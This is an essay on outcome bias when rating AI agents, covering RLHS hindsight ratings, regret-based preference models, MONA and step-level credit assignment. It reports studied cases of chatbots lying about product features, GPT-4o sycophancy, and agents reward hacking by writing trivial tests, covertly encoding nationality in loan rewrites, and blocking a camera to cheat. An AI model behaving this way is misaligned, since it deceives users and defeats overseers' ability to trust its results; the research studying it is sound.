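Telling raters to judge the decision itself has not removed the effect. Baron and Hershey gave this instruction, and König-Kersting and colleagues also asked about the decision and the outcome in separate questions. The result still affected both answers. These experiments had no comparison group without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the effect a little.

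Asking people to justify their ratings did not eliminate outcome bias in two studies. Aiyer and colleagues required every participant to give an explanation and still found a large effect, but participants wrote it after rating the decision, when an explanation can easily become a defence of the rating. Lewis and Simmons asked for a justification on the same page as the rating and also found outcome bias. Raters who knew from the start that a sceptical colleague would question their reasoning might rate decisions differently.

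Some indirect evidence supports Baron and Hershey's advice to reconstruct the decider's point of view. Sezer and colleagues' reminder about intentions worked in a similar way. Kneer and Skoczeń also found a smaller effect, especially on punishment, when people read both possible endings before learning which had happened. Neither experiment asked raters to reconstruct a decision after learning the result, which is what a reviewer usually has to do.

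Remedies for hindsight bias need separate evidence that they reduce outcome bias, because they aim to correct the rater's estimate of the odds. Fischhoff tried one such remedy, telling people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and it barely helped. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, giving people an expert's figure for the risk worked much better on their estimates, but it removed only about half of the outcome's effect on blame. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, everyone could work out the odds from the number of winning faces on the die, so a remedy for hindsight bias would have had little to correct.

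The best-supported of these remedies is to withhold the result until the rater has given a final rating. However, a rater with incomplete information then loses whatever the result could have revealed about the decision. Giving raters a trustworthy figure for the risk is a partial remedy, at least for blame. The evidence for stressing intentions beforehand and for thinking in terms of events comes from one research team each. Reconstructing the decision after a bad result might also help, as might warning raters that they will have to defend their reasoning, but none of these experiments directly tested either remedy on ratings of decision quality.

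## The view that raters of AI agents should see the result first

Someone who rates advice before seeing the result is partly rating how well they expect it to work, so an AI system that can raise this expectation can earn a high rating without being useful. Baron and Hershey's students didn't have this problem, because the physicians in their stories couldn't talk to them. But a chatbot's user often has little to go on except what the chatbot has said, and the result can show whether that was true.

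### Ratings that depend on a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, develop this argument for chatbots that advise people on what to buy. Advice does its good or harm later, when the person acts on it. They define the person's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow:

Utility = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one moment after the conversation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can observe this sum when the conversation ends, so a rating given at that point rests on an expectation. Liang and colleagues distinguish two:

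- **Foresight value:** the expected utility given what the person believes after talking to the chatbot.
- **Hindsight value:** the expected utility given a separate model of the world.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a cheap television has the 8K resolution she needs. The lie raises the foresight value, because she now believes she has found a bargain, but lowers the hindsight value, because she will buy a television that she can't use. Training on foresight ratings therefore rewards the lie. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people (or here, a training process) optimize for it.

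Waiting for real results is slow and means letting real customers make bad purchases. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also points out that long-term effects are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour, because so much else happens in a person's life.

Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the result. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another language model, called a world model, then predicts what the customer got, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't bias them in its own favor because the world model has no access to the conversation.

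### The television shop

In the main experiment, a shop offers three products of one kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see a table of all the features. The customer needs one particular feature and in some versions also wants the lowest price.

Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the only two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from the cheaper one and 0.77 from the other.

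The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger Llama model played the customer, the rater and the world model. The rater read conversations from two shops and chose the more satisfactory one, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training. For one set of chatbots, the rater chose without seeing the result, while for another it first saw whether the purchased product had the required feature.

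The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with two training methods, one that fits a reward model and one that trains directly on the preferences. Satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | After the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on preferences | Before the result | 0.95 | −0.51 |
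| Directly on preferences | After the result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When raters judged before seeing the result, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Satisfaction was 0.97, almost the highest possible, but average utility was −0.71, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. The chatbots trained on hindsight ratings did much better, but their utility of 0.18 was only a little better than buying nothing.

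Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. When they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, less accurate model, utility was 0.12 with a reward model. This supports their claim that the simulated results don't have to be very accurate.

### Two hundred human shoppers

A simulated customer may be easier to fool than a person, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings. They asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

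| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one was far more useful. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the result did not correlate significantly with utility. A developer who had only the ratings from before the result would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

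Immediate feedback also seems to have caused trouble in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Small trials before the launch had suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But the update combined several changes, so the effect of immediate ratings can't be isolated, and neither post reports whether later ratings would have prevented the problem.

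### What the rater could have known without the result

The immediate raters in the television shop lacked actor information because only the chatbot could see the table of features. Learning the result gave the hindsight raters a small part of what was in that table. Liang and colleagues did not test raters who saw the whole table without learning the result. Such raters would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution at once.

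The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on users who cannot check what a chatbot tells them, but weaker evidence against foresight ratings from someone who has the full record of an agent's run, which would normally include the table. But a record can be too long or too technical for a rater to check every claim in it, and seeing the result may then be the easiest way to discover a lie.

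A rater who sees the result can still miss a lie. In one case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop has two, priced at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentions only the $950 one and says that nothing else meets the requirement. The customer buys it and finds that the racks do adjust. The purchase scores 0.81 on the utility measure, and the customer never learns that the other dishwasher was $180 cheaper. To notice the lie, a rater would have to know about the products that the customer didn't buy.

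Utility measures how well the customer did rather than how well the chatbot decided. If a customer ignores honest advice and buys the wrong television, utility is −1. If a chatbot lies about a feature that the customer doesn't need, utility may not change. A developer may reasonably care most about customers' welfare, but raters judging decision quality should rate an honest chatbot above a lying one in both cases.

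### Credit for opening the microwave

Hindsight may also help a rater who has the full record up to the decision, because the purpose of an early step can be unclear until later steps use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, studied this with decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of text. They tested six models but focused on one called JEV.

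Many of the tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to move and use objects. JEV was bad at tasks whose parts had to happen in order. When told to put a heated mug on a table, it tended to put the mug down without heating it first. In situations like this, it gave the premature placement a probability of 63.8% and steps towards the required change, such as heating, only 14.6%. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the goal, so that JEV only had to heat the mug, the probability of steps towards the change rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the right step, but it favoured the easier placement when the goal included both.

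They then had JEV judge actions in recorded runs. It saw either the prefix, which ended with the action and left out its effect, or the whole run. In one run, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. These are some of JEV's scores, from 0 to 1, for whether each step helped:

| Step | Score from the prefix | Score from the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
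| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Takes the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

When JEV judged from the prefix alone, it made the same mistake it had made as the actor. Seeing the rest of the run corrected much of that mistake, although JEV still scored putting the cold mug away higher than going to the microwave. The prefix contained all the task information the agent had, so the later steps helped JEV interpret facts it already had rather than supplying facts that only the agent had.

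JEV's score for the useless second look barely changed, and its score for the premature placement fell. If JEV had been responding only to the run's success, it might have raised all the scores.

### Two questions about the same action

The benefit depended on which question Liu and colleagues asked. One was how likely the agent was to complete the task if it took this action and then continued as usual. The other was whether the action had contributed usefully to the goal.

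A judge who has seen the whole run knows, or can often guess, the answer to the first question, and that answer is the same for every action in the run. Across 462 runs, JEV's scores for this question were on average only 0.05 higher for actions that completed part of the task than for actions that did nothing. For the question about contribution, the difference was 0.36.

To find out which scores were best for training, Liu and colleagues used them to train a small language model. The agent attempted each task eight times, and the basic method reinforced attempts that did better than the group's average. This gives every action in an attempt the same credit, called the outcome advantage. They adjusted it for each action:

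Credit = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score in the group)

They trained agents with each combination of question and record, on ALFWorld and on a simulated online shop called WebShop. The table compares the percentages of tasks that the agents completed:

| What JEV saw | What JEV was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (outcome rewards alone) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
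| Prefix | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

JEV completed 42.9% of ALFWorld tasks, and the best agent completed almost twice as many. On tasks with a required order, the agent completed 86.8% and JEV completed 14.7%. So a model that chooses badly can still be a useful judge once it has seen what happened next.

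Most of the improvement came from scoring individual actions, which didn't require hindsight. With the better of the two prefix questions, the agent made about 60% of the total gain on ALFWorld and 75% on WebShop. Seeing the whole run added 3.9 points on ALFWorld and 3.7 on WebShop. The ALFWorld difference is close to the variation between repeated evaluations of the same agent, and Liu and colleagues appear to have trained each agent only once. The advantage of hindsight was clearer on tasks with a required order, where it was at least 6.9 points. When the agent had to move two objects in either order, a prefix judge did better (73.6% against 65.3%).

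Raters that saw the whole run and predicted success produced the worst agent on ALFWorld, slightly below the one trained on outcome rewards alone. Knowing the result had affected their rating of every action, much as a patient's death lowered ratings of the decision to operate. On WebShop, however, the same combination easily beat outcome rewards.

The more successful question also included a warning to JEV that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress", and that later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful. This is close to an instruction to avoid outcome bias. The other question had no such warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking about contribution from the effect of the warning. Similar instructions did not remove outcome bias in people, but they may work better on a model.

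### Other evidence on hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also used the end of a run to decide which steps deserved credit. They showed the agent's own model the successful ending and measured how probable each action then became. The theory behind their method compares this with the action's probability before the ending was known:

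Hindsight ratio = P(action, given success) / P(action)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success, divided by its overall probability, equals the probability of success after the action divided by the overall probability of success. Suppose one courier delivers 95% of parcels on time and another delivers 70%. If an agent chooses each courier half the time, 82.5% of its parcels arrive on time. The ratio is then 0.95/0.825, or about 1.15, for the better courier and about 0.85 for the worse one. Neither ratio depends on whether today's parcel arrives on time.

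However, the method multiplies the ratio by the reward that the run earned. If a late parcel earns nothing, the product is zero for either courier, and the agent gets no credit for having chosen well. With a larger agent than the one in the table above, Tan and colleagues raised the success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop's shopping tasks. Their method also beat other training methods at answering questions using search.

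Results on harder tasks are mixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, tested four agents on software, data and scientific tasks in a computer terminal. A separate model commented on each action in a failed or successful attempt, after seeing either the whole attempt or only the part up to that action. The agent then started the task again with those comments. Two agents succeeded more often with comments based on the whole attempt than with comments based on part of it (by 1.9 and 1.1 percentage points), one succeeded equally often, and one succeeded less often (by 3.3 points).

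A more elaborate method that also used the whole attempt beat both kinds of comment for all four agents. It divided the attempt into subtasks, recorded what had worked, and checked whether later steps had solved earlier problems. Perhaps a long record is useful only to a judge who can organize it. When the researchers instead gave the agents the record of the first attempt and its actual test results, two agents did better than with the elaborate method and two did worse. All of this feedback guided a second attempt at the same task and did not train the agent, so the comparison with ALFWorld is indirect.

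### Checking the final state

Results are also practical to use because a program can often check them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent's outcome as the final state of its environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a coding task, the check can be running the program's tests. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, and they aren't affected by how confident the agent's closing message sounds.

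Anthropic also advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents often find valid solutions that the test's designers never considered, and a grader who insists on a particular sequence of steps would mark those solutions wrong. This reasoning resembles the argument that punishing accidents can teach people precautions that the punisher never thought of.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. In one test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the check marked this as a failure. On another benchmark, the same model first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that required 96.124991… and so rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup. Anthropic therefore recommends that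 people regularly read the records of runs, both to find such errors and to make sure agents can't pass by cheating.

A check of the final state is most useful when the agent's actions determine the result. In the parcel case, a program could confirm that a booking exists, but the agent would pass whichever courier it chose. To learn anything about that choice from the result, the developer would have to wait for the delivery, which also depends on luck.

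### When luck affects the result

The shopping and household experiments in favour of hindsight involve very little luck. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and a mug that has been through the simulated microwave is hot. A bad result here is therefore good evidence of bad advice or a wasted step. Outcome bias can do harm only if good decisions sometimes fail by chance, so these experiments can't measure that harm.

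ALFWorld does involve some luck, because an agent may have to search for an object. Suppose it looks for a mug in the most likely cabinet and finds the cabinet empty. The agent was right to start there, but if a judge who has seen the whole run is asked whether the step helped, they could fairly answer no. Even the better of the two questions measures how much a step contributed, which can differ from how good the decision was.

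The theory behind RLHS does allow for chance, but it gives luck full weight. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough into the future will choose between two runs almost as an ideal rater would. Their ideal rater compares the sum of rewards that each run actually obtained, known as the partial return (R):

P(prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

The number β measures how sensitive the rater is to a difference in rewards. Suppose β is 2, an on-time parcel is worth 1 and a late one is worth 0. If the better courier delivers late and the worse one on time, this rater will prefer the run with the worse courier about 88% of the time. Other researchers would have raters compare expected rewards, which exclude luck.

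Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an expectation too, but their raters see one simulated result at a time. The method relies on many such samples to recover the average, so it depends on whether luck averages out in training. A world model could instead simulate the delivery a hundred times with each courier, and the rater would see that the first was late in five runs and the second in thirty. The agent still could not influence the forecast, and the rater would not need to know what happened to this particular parcel.

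## The view that raters of AI agents should judge only what the agent knew

An agent that buys a lottery ticket has made a bad decision, even if it wins a lot of money. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to criticize the usual way of turning preferences into a reward model, which can treat the winning ticket as a good purchase. They propose comparing runs by the quality of the agent's decisions, excluding the effects of luck.

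### Two formulas for a preference

To fit a reward model, developers have to assume something about how a rater's choice between two runs depends on the rewards. The usual assumption, as in the theory behind RLHS, is that raters compare partial returns, which include luck:

P(prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of the two runs, e is about 2.718, and the rater's sensitivity β is 1. This is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the returns are equal and approaches 100% as R₁ rises further above R₂.

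Knox and colleagues replace the returns with regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available ones in expected value:

P(prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G₂ − G₁)))

G₁ and G₂ are the regrets of the two runs. They appear in reverse order because less regret is better.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1 million. The chance is worth 10 cents, so buying the ticket loses $1.90 on average. If an agent buys a ticket and wins, a rater who compares partial returns will almost certainly prefer that run to one in which the agent keeps its $2. A rater who compares regret will tend to prefer the run in which the agent keeps its money, because buying has a regret of $1.90 whether the ticket wins or not.

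A second example shows how raters who compare returns can leave out information the developer needs. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. A loss is worth -10. The gamble is better on average if a win is worth 11, but the safe option is better if a win is worth 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent rater who compares returns ranks a win first, the safe option second and a loss last, so no number of these preferences would tell the developer whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret would rank both results of the gamble above the safe option when a win is worth 11, and below it when a win is worth 9.

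This proof assumes that raters never make mistakes. If they disagree more often when two returns are close, as the logistic formula implies, how often they disagree provides some of the missing information.

### Taking luck out of each step

To calculate regret, let V(s) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from its current situation, s. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The regret of one step is the difference, and the regret of a run is the sum over its steps:

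Regret of a step = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Knox and colleagues derive this from a simpler measure that works only when nothing is left to chance. It compares what the agent could have expected with what it got, which is the reward r plus the value V(s′) of the new situation:

Shortfall = V(s) − (r + V(s′))

When chance plays a part, a good choice can have a large shortfall. They therefore add a correction for luck, which is the difference between what the agent got and what its action was worth on average:

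Luck = (r + V(s′)) − Q(s, a)

In the sum of the shortfall and the luck, everything that depends on the result cancels out. The table shows this for the two couriers who deliver on time in 95% and 70% of cases, counting a punctual parcel as 1 and a late one as 0:

| Courier and result | Shortfall | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% courier, late | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 95% courier, on time | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
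| 70% courier, late | 0.95 | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| 70% courier, on time | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With a sensitivity of β = 2, a rater who judges by regret prefers the better courier about 62% of the time, whatever happens to the parcels. The rater who judges by partial return prefers the worse courier 88% of the time when that courier gets lucky.

### A delivery game without luck

Knox and colleagues then tested which formula better describes real preferences. They recruited people online to learn a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination, paying for each move, collecting coins and avoiding sheep. The players compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

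The regret formula predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This is a modest improvement, which raises the probability typically given to people's actual choices from about 54% to 57%. Agents trained on small samples of the data, roughly 20 to 90 preferences, also did better with the regret formula. With larger samples, both formulas led to near-optimal driving.

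However, the van always went where the player sent it, so the experiment could not show whether people discount luck. In a game without chance, regret differs from partial return only because it includes the value of the situations at the start and end of the path. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with one car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet and another that has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher return so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The human data therefore show that people consider where a path leads.

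The researchers said they only suspected that people could judge either decisions or results when chance was involved, and that training or the design of the rating page could influence which they judged.

### Asking raters to judge the decision

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested that suspicion with versions of the same game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed people the regret or partial return of each path, taught them to calculate it, or just changed the question. They asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret, and which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgement by partial return. The control groups who rated without training or numbers usually answered "Which path do you prefer?"

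| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, then used another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |
| Changed the question in a game with luck | 10 | Not tested | Small, not significant |

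Showing raters the regret figure worked, but a developer who could calculate regret exactly wouldn't need raters. Teaching people to calculate regret worked in the game they had practised but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that people were tired, since those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The control group's preferences in the new game also fit the regret formula fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

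The game with luck is the most relevant to outcome bias. A van that entered a tunnel on its map came out of another one at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the van was far from its destination and a bad one when it was close, wherever it came out. Asking people about decision-making had no significant effect on their preferences in this game, and agents trained on the answers did better than the control in some comparisons but not in others. But asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted preferences significantly towards regret, although the researchers had meant that question to elicit a judgement that includes luck.

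These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they could easily have missed a useful effect. The statistical tests also compared individual preferences, about 50 from each person, so one or two unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. But the results give little reason to think that a better question is enough when the rater can see where the tunnel led. Similarly, in the experiments on people, instructions to judge the decision left much of the outcome effect in place.

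Language models respond unevenly to a similar instruction. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 models wrote a lesson from a run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Telling the lesson-writers to judge whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome" lowered the rate to 7.5%. The rate fell from 12.5% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but rose slightly for Mistral Large 4, from 16.9% to 18.4%.

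The models wrote lessons rather than ratings, and they still saw the outcome. Half of the records also lacked a statement that failures were independent, so the models could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign of a continuing fault. Most of the effect came from those records.

### Approval before the consequences

Results can mislead a rater even when luck plays no part, because an agent may learn to produce results that only look good. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by having an overseer approve each action without seeing what it leads to.

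Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA leaves out the later rewards and uses the overseer's judgement instead:

Credit for an action = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must not base the estimate on the action's observed consequences. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that succeeds several steps later, unless the overseer mistakes the setup for a good idea.

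The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

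In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same figures with more concern when the teacher was English. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

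In the third example, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original project's published data, that an agent with ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

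These comparisons are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to cheat, but they don't directly test whether a rater should see the result. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether an early step also received credit for later rewards.

A further loan experiment came closer to rating by outcome. The researchers had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision from the rewritten application, then based approval for the application on how that decision scored. The agent again learned to convey nationality, even though it received no credit for its own later rewards. An agent can therefore earn approval by manipulating results when approval depends on them.

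Simulating each courier's deliveries a hundred times has the same problem. Averaging the simulations would remove the luck from a parcel's arrival, but it wouldn't stop an agent from influencing the simulated result in an undesirable way if it could. Farquhar and colleagues regard approval based on simulated results as less safe than approval based on an overseer's own prediction, and approval based on the final real result as no better than ordinary training.

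MONA has the opposite weakness to RLHS. A chatbot that lies about a television does so in a single reply, and an overseer who can't check the claim may approve it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this single-step deception and that they would use other methods for it. They still consider foresight feedback safer than hindsight feedback for future systems that are much more capable than people. They did not recommend MONA for the systems in use in 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

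### Step-by-step supervision

Step-by-step supervision of reasoning is older than MONA. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Raters marked each step of a solution to a math problem, which worked better than marking only the final answer but required new labels for every subject. Cost is now much less of an obstacle. In their November 2026 experiments on ALFWorld and WebShop, Liu and colleagues paid $22 to $30 to have a model score every action in a training run.

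But a judge of single steps may still use hindsight. In *DENSE*, a model judge had to label an action that "looked reasonable locally" according to whether later events made it redundant or undid it. *CodeTracer* (2026) had annotators start from a failed test and trace the error back through earlier steps. But if a network timeout or a missing package spoiled a step, they marked it incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem.

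Tracing an error backwards is a sensible way to find a bug. When annotators use it to rate decisions, though, they look for a mistake because something went wrong, which is also the weakness of a review that begins after a patient has died.

### Rating one run in two stages

A developer could collect a foresight rating and still learn from the result. For the agent that books a courier, the procedure might be:

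1. The rater reads the record up to the booking, including the request and both couriers' delivery records.
2. The rater sees which courier the agent chose, estimates the chance that the parcel will arrive on time, and rates the decision from 0 to 10. The software locks both answers.
3. The rater sees the tracking page and rates the result on a separate scale.
4. The developer keeps both ratings.

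If the parcel is late, the agent might get 9 for the decision and 2 for the result. In a longer run, the rater could repeat the first two steps at each important decision, in order, so that later events can't affect earlier ratings.

After seeing the tracking page, the rater may realize they missed something, such as a strike notice in the third screenshot. They shouldn't change the locked rating, but they could flag the screenshot for a second rater who doesn't know the result. The developer would also have to look for overlooked details after on-time deliveries, or the second rater would know from a flag that the parcel was late.

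The developer also has to decide whether to show raters the agent's explanation of its choice. The explanation can reveal what the agent considered, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its actions makes it more likely to win approval by misleading the overseer.

Only parts of this procedure have evidence behind them:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rate the decision before seeing the result | Tested. It removed the effect of luck on rewards for investors. A model that rated agents' actions this way also improved their training, though less than the best hindsight ratings did. |
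| Lock the rating | A proposal. People who estimated a risk beforehand still let the result affect their later judgement of blame. |
| Rate the result on a separate scale | Tested only with people who already knew the result. It did not keep the result out of their ratings of the decision. |
| Keep both kinds of judgement | A proposal, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also make. |
| Use the whole procedure on an agent's run | A proposal. |

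Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the lottery example again to explain why both kinds of judgement are useful. The developer learns from ratings of results that winning is better than losing, and from ratings of decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake.

Developers can also use the results to check the raters. If a rater gives each of 200 bookings a 90% chance of arriving on time, about 180 should do so. If only 140 do, the rater is too optimistic, and the developer learns this without marking down any booking for bad luck. The check works only if the agent can't tamper with the results.

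### Can raters recognize a good decision in advance?

The most serious objection to foresight ratings is that the rater may be unable to tell which choice is good. The regret formula assumes that raters can recognize the best decision, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters with little expertise are less able to do this.

The ALFWorld experiments show how this can go wrong. Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments such as one where an agent stood at a table with a cold mug that it should have heated first. They continued the runs from these moments and had the model JEV score the first action in each successful continuation. JEV scored these actions 0.41 on average when it saw the run only up to that point and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five models they tested also gave higher scores in hindsight.

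When the agent made the mistake of putting the cold mug in the cabinet, JEV's score for that action rose from 0.79 to 0.90 once JEV was given the environment's immediate response. The score fell to 0.52 only when JEV was also given a quarter of what followed. A developer who reveals just the next observation, hoping to help the rater without revealing the result, could therefore make the rating worse.

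Yet JEV already had the relevant facts, and almost anyone would know that a hot mug has to go in the microwave first. If the rater is the problem, the developer can look for a better one or give the rater more time and help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a whole research project before approving an important action, because training doesn't have to happen in real time.

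Raters also don't need to be perfect. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route, and the regret formula still predicted their preferences better than partial return did. In the grid world with the camera, researchers added random errors to the approval signal. This made the agent less reliable at its task, but it could still perform well without cheating when they let it count rewards a few steps ahead.

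It is less clear how well this works when the overseer is itself a trained model. The original MONA agent in that grid world was trained with perfect approval scores, calculated from the correct way to do the task. Heath replaced these with scores from a model that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version of this model, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training (1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original). An agent that rarely manages to do anything is unlikely to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't very reassuring.

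The objection is hardest to answer when the agent is better than its rater. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a surprising move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts thought it looked like a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A foresight rater would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such moves.

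In Go, though, the rules determine who has won. When an agent writes software or gives financial advice, a strange strategy with an excellent result might be a discovery or a trick that games the test, and raters may not be able to tell which from the result alone. A developer who relies on foresight ratings gives up some discoveries to avoid rewarding tricks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliably the developer can measure success and how much harm a trick could do.

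Some decisions must be judged in advance. Someone who has to approve a large payment before an agent sends it, for example, can't wait to see how it turns out. Liu and colleagues note that their hindsight method is poorly suited to screening actions during a run, because the judge then has only the record so far.

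## Whether luck averages out when ratings train an agent

If luck cancels out over thousands of ratings, outcome bias only adds noise, and a developer has little reason to hide results from raters. Raters could then use the results to spot lies and wasted steps. This argument is correct under some conditions, which a simple model shows.

### A rating with some luck in it

Suppose a rater gives an action the rating

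R = Q + b(Y − Q)

Q is the action's expected value and Y is the value it produced, so Y − Q is luck. The rater gives luck a weight of b, so a rater with b = 0 judges only the decision and a rater with b = 1 judges only the result. The model and its payoffs are illustrations, not estimates of how real raters behave.

Since Q is the average of Y, luck is zero on average, and the average rating equals Q whatever b is:

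E[R] = Q + b(E[Y] − Q) = Q

With b = 0.5, the courier that delivers 95% of parcels on time gets 0.975 for a punctual parcel and 0.475 for a late one, which averages 0.95 over many deliveries. The courier that delivers 70% on time gets 0.85 and 0.35, which averages 0.70. One late parcel can give the better courier the lower rating, but the averages still rank the two correctly. The bias only adds variance, equal to b² times the variance of Y, so if b doubles, the same precision requires four times as many ratings.

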